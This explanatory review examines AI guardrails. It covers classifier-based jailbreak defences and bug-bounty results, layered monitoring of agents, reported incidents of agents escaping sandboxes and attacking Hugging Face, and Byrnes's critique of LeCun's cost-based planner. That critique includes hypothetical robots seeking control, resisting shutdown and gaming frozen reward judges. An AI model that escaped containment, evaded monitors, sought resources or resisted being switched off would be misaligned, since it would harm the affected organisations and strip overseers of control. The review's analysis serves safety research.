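Even with three possible actions at each step, there are more than 14 million 15-step plans. A value function avoids searching through them, but it can only learn about consequences that appear during training. A spill appears within a few seconds, but it may be months before anyone exploits a security flaw introduced by a coding agent, and a training run that ended when the code passed its tests would have recorded a success.

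#### An available safe action

This assumption is easiest to meet in conversation. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, and although that may leave someone without help in an emergency, it rarely makes things worse the way releasing a steering wheel does. Unlike a fast-moving car, a software agent can often pause and ask for approval, but it can't take back an email or a leaked password. A filter for such an agent therefore has to intervene before the irreversible step, while pausing is still safe.

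## How reliable are inference-time safeguards in deployed language models?

A chatbot can usually stop answering without making anything worse, so developers most often constrain it with a simple filter. A trained classifier reads the user's messages and the model's answers, and blocks whatever it scores as too harmful. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all offer such filters (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*).

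A classifier that blocks harmful answers closely resembles a learned cost model. It learns from examples labelled as harmful or harmless, its weights stay fixed while it is in use, and the developer sets a limit on its score. But a planner uses the score to find a better answer, whereas a classifier only blocks a bad one, leaving the user without an answer. This makes the classifier less useful but also harder to exploit by accident, because the system never searches for outputs with a low score, although attackers do.

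### Turning written rules into a classifier

Researchers at Anthropic built and tested one such system on a large scale. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a constitution, which here means a list in plain language of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. Under the rules on chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. They turned the rules into training data as follows:

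1. **Writing examples.** A language model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. **Cleaning.** Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. **Varying.** Language models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms.
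4. **Adding attacks and ordinary text.** A model invents new attacks, and the researchers add harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms.

To forbid something new, the developer edits the constitution, generates new data and retrains the classifier. Nobody has to label the examples one by one, and the language model stays the same. This supports the argument that a separate classifier is easier to change than a language model's weights, although mistakes in the constitution or the generated examples will carry over to the classifier.

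One classifier checks the input and another checks the output. After every token, the output classifier uses the text so far to score whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. This score is nearly the same as the value function in guided decoding, except that the system uses it only to stop answers. Users can read the answer as it appears, so the system has to stop promptly. In one test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and a participant's apparent success depended on that error.

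### Attacks on the first version

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous subject, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps. If a jailbreak gets detailed answers to only 60% of questions, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is 0.6%.

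Outsiders were invited to attack a prototype safeguard covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product.

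An improved version of the classifiers, covering only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with only its safety training. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

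Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. No one got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In the automated tests, no single transformation of the prompts had worked on every question, so those tests had made the system look stronger than it was. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, as it could in a real deployment.

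### A cheaper and stronger successor

The original classifiers read the input and the output separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier that reads each answer in the context of the conversation. The new classifier was more robust but needed 50% more computation.

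To reduce computation, a small classifier checked every conversation and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the language model's activations, the numbers it already computes as it writes. For one open model, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined both scores.

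Unfinished text complicated the probe's training, just as it complicates guided decoding. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the training labels every token with the verdict on the whole answer, the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards scoring it 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the training weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and react when the instructions begin. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it.

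They had people attack each version. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

| Version | Computation, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
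| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final version of its classifier adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, which removes one of the main practical objections to inference-time safeguards. InferenceGuard took about 20 times as long per answer as the unsteered model, but it also had to find a good answer, which a classifier doesn't have to do.

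The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But the paid participants hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, while experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers of that kind may not have tested the final version yet.

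The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the older design, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused slightly less often than the final one. Still, 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 requests, which few users would notice.

### What the classifiers add to training

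Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributed, using a random sample of prompts from the attacks on their prototype. The model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

None of the four configurations put an untrained model behind both classifiers, so the results don't directly test whether classifiers can replace safety training. If the classifiers had caught the same share of the untrained model's harmful answers, about 0.6% of the attacks would have succeeded, which suggests that they could. However, the sample contains few of the plain requests that a safety-trained model refuses easily, because the participants wrote these prompts to get past such a model.

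On ordinary requests, the training matters a great deal. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Its effect depends on how many harmful outputs reach it:

| Share of all outputs | Half are harmful | 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and passed | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Harmless and passed | 47.5% | 94.05% |
| Blocked | 52% | 5.94% |
| **Harmful share of what passes** | **about 1%** | **about 0.01%** |

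The filter is equally accurate with both models, but users of the trained model see about a hundred times fewer harmful answers than users of the untrained model. They also get an answer 94% of the time, compared with 48%.

The second column shows that when only 1% of outputs are harmful, five out of six blocked outputs are harmless. A developer whose model is already fairly safe therefore needs a filter with a false-alarm rate far below 5%. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% is one hundredth of that.

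### When both layers miss the same thing

The table assumes that the filter catches the same share of harmful outputs after training as before. The outputs that remain after training may well be harder to catch, because training removes the obvious cases first and the rest may be disguised or ambiguous enough that the filter misses them too.

In the worst case, training removes only outputs that the filter would have caught anyway. The harmful outputs that got past the filter before training, 0.5% of all outputs, would still get past it. If training makes harmful outputs 50 times rarer, from 50% of all outputs to 1%, the filter then misses half of them instead of one in a hundred. About 0.5% of what users see would be harmful, which is half the share before training but far more than the 0.01% expected if the filter still missed only one in a hundred.

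Attackers make safeguards more likely to fail on the same prompts because they keep the prompts that defeat every layer and discard the rest. Developers can add to this overlap by using the same constitution and similar generated examples to shape both the model's refusals and the classifier, since a gap in the rules then becomes a gap in both.

In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, about 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the trained model alone, compared with 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that training had failed to stop.

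Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between safeguards more directly. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the probe adds almost no computation. These results are encouraging for layered defences and suggest that a second layer should use different evidence from the first, such as activations instead of text.

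### How developers divide the work

Developers currently use classifiers to supplement training, not replace it. Training prevents OpenAI's Astra from complying with most requests written to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring for the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover only weapons, so the company relies on Claude's training and any other safeguards it runs to prevent other harms.

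OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring while it is training a model, because it can't yet be confident in the model's alignment. As more people get access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. OpenAI therefore expects to depend more on trained behaviour in deployment, whereas LeCun would depend on guardrails at that stage.

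OpenAI had already argued that developers should assess these layers together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

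The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines with three parts. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, containment should stop a model from leaving its sandbox, and live monitoring should pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies to a deployed model with a filter. A developer who claims that several layers make a system safe would need evidence that the layers fail on different inputs.

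### Narrow coverage

Constitutional Classifiers work as well as they do partly because weapons are a narrow subject with fairly clear rules. Even on this subject, Sharma and colleagues found that the improved classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

Covering more kinds of harm would add false alarms. If a developer ran a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF, and each wrongly blocked 0.05% of requests, together they could wrongly block up to 0.7%. That is probably optimistic, since insults and bad medical advice are harder to define than instructions for making nerve gas. Filtering can't fix some faults, such as flattery, because blocking a flattering answer doesn't give the user an honest one.

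Fine-tuning covers all these subjects at once, because it can reward good answers as well as discourage bad ones. But its coverage is uneven, and a developer can't easily strengthen refusals on one subject without affecting other behaviour. Adding a classifier for nerve agents, by contrast, barely changes the model's answers about cooking.

### Harm spread over many steps

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to work for long periods. When employees began using the model, it failed in ways that tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, improved the training and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved,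 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

By October, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of agents into a four-layer system, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Probes screen the model's activations, an AI reviewer reads the flagged activity, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed. This sample will miss most single incidents, but if the probes miss the same kind of incident 20 times, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs and from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

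OpenAI tested the monitoring system on recorded activity from the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded when it ran the test, and recorded agents can't react to being monitored. A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

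This kind of monitor detects a problem after it has started, so it works only if the response comes before the harm is done. A response within half an hour is soon enough for an attack that lasts more than a day, but far too late for a leaked password.

Long inputs are also difficult for filters. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that can use an AI agent to examine a prompt in several steps. If the filter doesn't block the prompt, it adds a report on the risks before passing the prompt to the language model. In their tests, the agent did better than a quick classifier when harmful intent was disguised or scattered through a long text. But when a prompt isn't blocked, this safeguard still depends on the model acting on the report.

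Fine-tuning has the same difficulty with long tasks, since training mostly on short exchanges gives a model few chances to learn to detect when its tenth step goes too far. However, the fine-tuned model has its whole context available at each step, so a second system doesn't have to reread it.

### Filters that users can remove

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they were released openly or stolen, can run the model without its safety filter. Doing so requires no training data or skill. A probe reads the model's activations, but it is no harder to remove than a text classifier because the model works the same way without it.

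People can also remove trained refusals by fine-tuning the model. This takes some data, computation and knowledge, so trained refusals deter casual users more than a filter they can leave out, but they won't stop anyone determined. When a company runs the model on its own servers, the filter is more durable because it stays in place when a customer's fine-tuning weakens the refusals. A text classifier is especially robust to fine-tuning because it reads only text. A probe may need retraining, since fine-tuning can change the activations it was trained on.

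### Filters weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues prove that some failures of filtering are unavoidable, assuming that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Under that assumption, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also prove that harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to an output filter that runs for longer than the model.

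These theorems show that certain models can exist, but Ball and colleagues constructed those models for the proofs and accept that the models' behaviour may be contrived. The second theorem also uses a specially constructed definition of harm. The proofs therefore give no failure rate for a filter on Claude or ChatGPT, and they are compatible with Anthropic's finding that a filter that uses very little compute stops most real attacks. They do rule out a general guarantee that a small external filter will make any model safe, however well a developer trains the filter.

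Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This counts against any plan to leave a language model without safety training and rely on a much smaller judge. It applies less clearly to a probe, which uses the results of the model's own computation. Fine-tuning has a similar advantage, because a model with enough computing power to understand a disguised request could also learn to refuse it. It may not learn to do so reliably, however. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer.

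## Would guardrail costs hold for systems more capable than today's?

LeCun thinks guardrail costs would hold for more capable systems. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that an agent built to LeCun's 2022 design would probably be motivated to escape human control. No one has built such an agent yet, so the dispute is mostly about what the design implies.

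### LeCun's case for built-in drives

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed giving AI systems a "maternal instinct" towards people rather than having people try to dominate AI (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. He wants developers to build systems that can act only to pursue goals people set for them, and only within guardrails (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*).

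He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his simpler examples, rules against running people over and against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

The argument that guardrail costs would hold for more capable systems is stronger than it may look. LeCun's planner chooses between plans only by their costs, so nothing outside those costs can lead it to ignore the guardrails, the way an employee's other motives can lead them to ignore a company's rules. If the guardrails are strict limits, the planner discards any plan that it predicts will breach one, however useful the plan is. A more intelligent system should then be safer, because a better world model is better at predicting when a plan would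 hurt someone.

LeCun also points to evolution, which gave animals drives without teaching them each behaviour. The drive to protect their young has a side effect: people and many other animals also look after helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. He thinks hardwired objectives could work the same way in a machine.

He expects engineers to get the details right gradually. In 2023 he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Taylor, 2023, in Fortune). In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over.

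The 2026 incidents haven't changed his mind. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. The agents involved were also not the kind of planners he proposes. In a talk that April, he said that today's AI has no concept of how its actions might affect the world (Brown University, 2026).

His explanation, that the agents did what people asked and the sandboxes failed to contain them, doesn't fit every case. In UK AISI's live cyber challenge, some agents acted against real people or organisations even though their instructions specified which networks they could attack. Better containment might have stopped those agents, but they were not doing exactly what they had been asked.

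### What the 2022 paper leaves open

Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's picture of how an intelligent agent might work. He objects to the intrinsic cost, the fixed half of the cost module. LeCun writes that its design "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", but he gives only a few phrases about what should go into it, such as making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. He provides no code for such a drive and no detailed argument that it would make an agent kind or controllable.

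The comparison with evolution doesn't fill this gap. Byrnes agrees that human kindness shows such drives are probably possible, since something in most people's brains produces them. But nobody knows how that mechanism works, and it may depend on growing up in a human body among other people. People also have selfish drives, which sometimes override the kind ones. LeCun's example of animals that care for other species shows a further difficulty, because a drive that evolved for one purpose has ended up applying to something else. That unplanned result is pleasant, but others might not be.

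### Why harmless drives can lead an agent to seek control

Some of the drives that LeCun does list could make an agent harder to control because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents anyone from changing that goal.

For example, a robot might have a cost for a low battery, which the paper compares to hunger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running out of power costs the robot 100, and that there is a 2% chance in the next month that nobody will recharge it. Its expected cost is 2. Getting its own key to the charging room would add 0.5 for effort but reduce the risk to 0.1%, for a total of 0.6, so a planner that minimises cost would get the key. A guardrail that adds 5 for taking keys would prevent this, but the robot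 might get the same benefit by persuading someone to leave the door open. The designers would have to anticipate every such route or find a general definition of seeking control.

The problem remains even though a cost can't fall below zero. A robot with a full battery and a present cost of zero can still lower its expected future cost by making sure it can always recharge.

Byrnes makes the same argument about pain and curiosity. An agent with a drive for new experiences has a reason to seek control if people might not give it enough to explore. He argues that removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People who feel hunger and pain can be excellent colleagues, but they usually also have separate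 motives for kindness. A person without those motives may cooperate only while it benefits them.

LeCun still wants AI to have something like curiosity. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says future AI should be able to judge how reliable its predictions are, and that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, "you should take the action, observe the result" and correct the model. This is good advice for science, which he was discussing. But the robot safety filter that best handles unfamiliar situations treats high uncertainty as a failure, so a curious agent would be drawn to the actions that such a filter blocks. Curiosity and the filter could coexist if the agent explored only where mistakes were harmless, but it would need a reliable way to recognise those places.

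How much control an agent would seek depends on how far ahead it plans. The robot gets the key only if it can plan a month ahead and predict what staff will do. Planners in current robot experiments look only a few movements ahead, so this part of Byrnes's argument barely applies to them. It applies more to long-running software agents. When an agent leaves its sandbox to finish a task, it gains access that would help with almost any task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But these agents run on language models and don't plan with explicit costs, so they are only indirect evidence about LeCun's design.

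### A frozen judge of human happiness

Since the paper doesn't explain how an agent would perceive joy or pain, Byrnes works out one way to do it. He stresses that this is a guess at what LeCun has in mind. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

1. Is the robot interacting with people?
2. Are people nearby experiencing joy?
3. Is the robot in people's company?
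4. Is someone praising it?
5. Is someone in pain?

The first four ratings raise the scene's combined score and the fifth lowers it. Developers train a network to predict this score, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost, so that a high score means a low cost.

Byrnes describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on opiates, and they deliriously thank it for continuing. In the other, the robot finds that films of happy people also score highly, even though no real people are present. It starts making its own films, discovers while adjusting the editing settings that certain textures raise the score much further, and plays the result on a loop.

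These failures have different causes. Suppose the score is the sum of the first four ratings minus the fifth, so that the highest possible rating is 39. With invented numbers, the scenes might come out like this:

| Scene | Score from careful human raters | Score from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a family cook dinner | 23 | 23 |
| Drugged people praising the robot | 39 | 39 |
| Robot alone with its edited film | 3 | 60 |

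The network labels the drugged people correctly on the questions it was trained to answer. More labelled video wouldn't help, because the designers chose the wrong questions. With the film, the questions are adequate, but the network gives a wildly wrong answer for an image unlike anything in its training data. Both scenes score better than cooking dinner, so a planner that could bring about either one would choose it over cooking dinner.

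The film may seem harmless, but people would probably want to switch it off, and the robot would then have a reason to stop them.

#### Two generalisation problems

The film illustrates the first of two generalisation problems. A network trained on labelled examples has to score situations that the AI later brings about, and those may be very different from the examples. The second problem concerns the critic, the trainable half of the cost module. The critic learns from the agent's past, so it would have no data on a new technology that a very capable agent might invent.

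Byrnes relates these problems to two terms from AI safety. Outer alignment means that the intrinsic cost is low when the agent does what its designers intended. Inner alignment means that a plan appeals to the agent to the extent that it would really lead to a low intrinsic cost. Outer alignment fails if the critic correctly predicts that the film will get a high score, and inner alignment fails if the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for an untested machine.

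In both cases, the agent's search tends to find the errors, as in ordinary overoptimisation. But a system that can create new situations can find many more errors than one that only chooses among ordinary answers.

The agent keeps training the critic but not the frozen network, so only the critic can learn from its mistakes. If a plan turns out badly, the agent can learn to avoid similar ones, which helps after a spilled drink but not after an irreversible disaster.

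One possible remedy is a penalty for unfamiliar plans, similar to the uncertainty threshold in robot filters. Byrnes thinks there may be a promising idea here, but says the most obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

#### What should the frozen judge look at?

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's internal representation rather than from raw video. Byrnes replied that this might lessen the first problem but wouldn't remove it, and would make labelling harder. If the agent notices that someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score may depend on which of those facts the representation encodes, and labellers can't easily tell.

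A fixed cost also conflicts with a world model that keeps learning. Suppose one number in the representation is high whenever a person is close, and the cost module uses it to keep the robot away from people. If further training reorganises the representation, that number may come to track something else, and the unchanged cost module will steer the robot away from that instead. Freezing the encoder that produces the representation, as V-JEPA 2 did, avoids this but limits what the agent can learn to recognise. Another reader suggested updating the world model slowly enough for the guardrails and the people supervising them to keep up.

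### Are these problems specific to planners?

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, written soon after LeCun published his paper, points out that costs in this architecture are mathematically equivalent to rewards in reinforcement learning. If the reward for each state is minus its cost, then

minimising c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … = maximising r(s₁) + r(s₂) + …

A cost of 5 for carrying hot water near a child is the same as a reward of −5. Calling it a cost may emphasise that the drive is part of the agent and doesn't come from a supervisor, as the post suggests, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward.

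In the comments on the post, one reader argued that the agent has no single fixed objective, because the configurator can change the weights on its costs. Another replied that the agent still chooses each action by comparing expected costs at that moment. The second point seems to be enough for Byrnes's argument. Changeable weights may even add a risk, since the agent could weaken a guardrail by lowering its weight, without altering the guardrail itself.

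The first generalisation problem applies equally to RLHF's reward model. The GPT-4o update that flattered users resulted from rewarding approval, much as the praise term does in Byrnes's example. RLHF also has a version of the second problem, because a fine-tuned model may respond to a new kind of prompt in ways the reward model would score poorly.

RLHF still has an advantage, because its search ends before release and its KL penalty makes very strange outputs rare. LeCun's planner searches again for every task, and if it builds plans from basic movements, nothing steers it toward ordinary human behaviour. A developer could change that by having the actor propose plans that resemble what people do. RLHF's advantage also shrinks when developers add a lot of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, since that training can reward unexpected strategies.

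Some of the objections apply even without a very capable planner. A badly worded rating question or a cost module that reads a changed representation could cause trouble in a simple robot. The filter that failed on stiff bags of M&M's generalised poorly, and the policy it supervised was not very capable. Acquiring keys, inventing technology and discovering adversarial textures by editing films require much greater abilities, so experiments on present robots can't settle those objections.

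### Do simple physical limits escape the critique?

A cap on force avoids much of this problem because a sensor measures force directly. The cap requires no network trained on labelled video and no human ratings that could be misinterpreted.

A cap on force is more reliable when it is built into the motors, so that they can't push harder than 50 newtons whatever the world model predicts. If the planner instead rejects any movement with a predicted force above 50 newtons, an error in the world model can let a stronger one through, and the search will favour such errors whenever extra force helps with the task. If a cost depends on a sensor reading, a capable agent could also lower the reading by interfering with the sensor.

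A limit on a robot's motor force holds however intelligent the planner is, but it covers only one kind of harm. A sharp knife can cut skin with less force than it takes to lift a full kettle, so a limit that lets a robot carry the kettle may still let it cut someone. A capable planner could also use a tool, another machine or a person's help to do what the robot can't do alone.

LeCun's rule about swinging an arm near people goes further, but it needs a perception system that can recognise people and knives, and because that system has to learn, it can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Submission and empathy, the two guardrails LeCun considers essential, would be the hardest for engineers to hardwire. An agent that gets a low cost for obeying instructions could influence which instructions people give, and empathy requires judging what someone else feels.

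### Is a separate cost easier to audit?

Auditability may be the best argument for LeCun's design. *Safety Implications* argues that an explicit planner would be much easier to understand than a policy whose goals are spread through its weights, because the planner chooses an action for a clear reason, which is that it predicted the action would lead to a low-cost state. If people can decode the predicted states, they can check each plan for catastrophes before the agent carries it out.

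A log could record that the robot with the kettle rejected the direct route because the cost for hot water near a child was 5, and chose the detour at a total cost of 6. An auditor could also test the cost module on thousands of scenes without running the robot. If the module gave a low cost to a scene with a child under the kettle, the auditor would have found a specific fault.

An auditor can test RLHF's reward model separately, just as they can test the cost module in LeCun's planner. But a perfect score for the reward model doesn't show what the language model learned from it. LeCun's planner scores its plans with the tested module itself, though an agent that has distilled its plans into a fast policy can act without using the module.

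Reading the plan is the difficult part, because V-JEPA 2's predictions are long lists of numbers without labels such as "child" or "kettle". *Safety Implications* suggests that researchers could learn to interpret them. A reader replied that this looks "extraordinarily hard if not impossible", but said the problem is even worse in other approaches. A second network could translate the predictions into words, but it might mistranslate the unfamiliar ones, which matter most.

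The log can also mislead an auditor. For the robot with its film, it would correctly record a very low cost, and the auditor would notice a problem only by looking at what the robot was doing. According to the post, developers might also train the modules together in a way that lets the world model or configurator learn hidden policies of its own, and a sufficiently powerful agent could learn how the checks work and avoid them.

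Byrnes also suggests that if people could interpret the critic well enough, they could check directly whether the plans it rates highly match the designers' intentions, even if the intrinsic cost were imperfect. The argument for auditability is plausible, but neither post reports an experiment on whether auditors find more faults in a separate cost than in a fine-tuned model.

### Can engineers fix the guardrails as they go?

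LeCun and his colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Byrnes's specific points about the intrinsic cost, the frozen network or the critic. LeCun had discussed instrumental convergence before; a comment on *Safety Implications* mentions a 2019 Facebook debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The commenter had the impression that LeCun thinks mainly about safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, and much less about specifying the right values in advance.

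LeCun's more recent remarks in *Learning Abstractions* are consistent with that. He expects scientists to direct AI systems that are better at research than they are, because "we will still be their boss". That doesn't explain what would keep a more capable system under their direction.

Byrnes thinks developers should work out the intrinsic cost before they make the rest of the architecture powerful. Otherwise, they might discover and even publish a way to build capable agents with no regard for people before anyone knows how to build kind ones. LeCun's support for open release makes it more important to work out the intrinsic cost first, since nobody can take back a published design.

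*Safety Implications* expects the work to resemble making self-driving cars safe, with heavy testing and redundancy. This is closer to LeCun's view, but the post warns that it could be expensive. A rule of thumb from computer systems is that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost a hundred times as much. Whether an AI causes a catastrophe would then depend largely on how much power its owners give it, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they check its plans. LeCun's criticism of the leaky sandboxes suggests that some companies already neglect such precautions.

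Some evidence supports gradual correction. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials far less often than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic made this improvement within a year, after visible failures and with current methods, so the result supports LeCun's confidence in engineering more than his architecture. But gradual correction works only if engineers can see failures while they are still small, which is harder when a model identifies a situation as a possible test, as Mythos 5.2 sometimes did.
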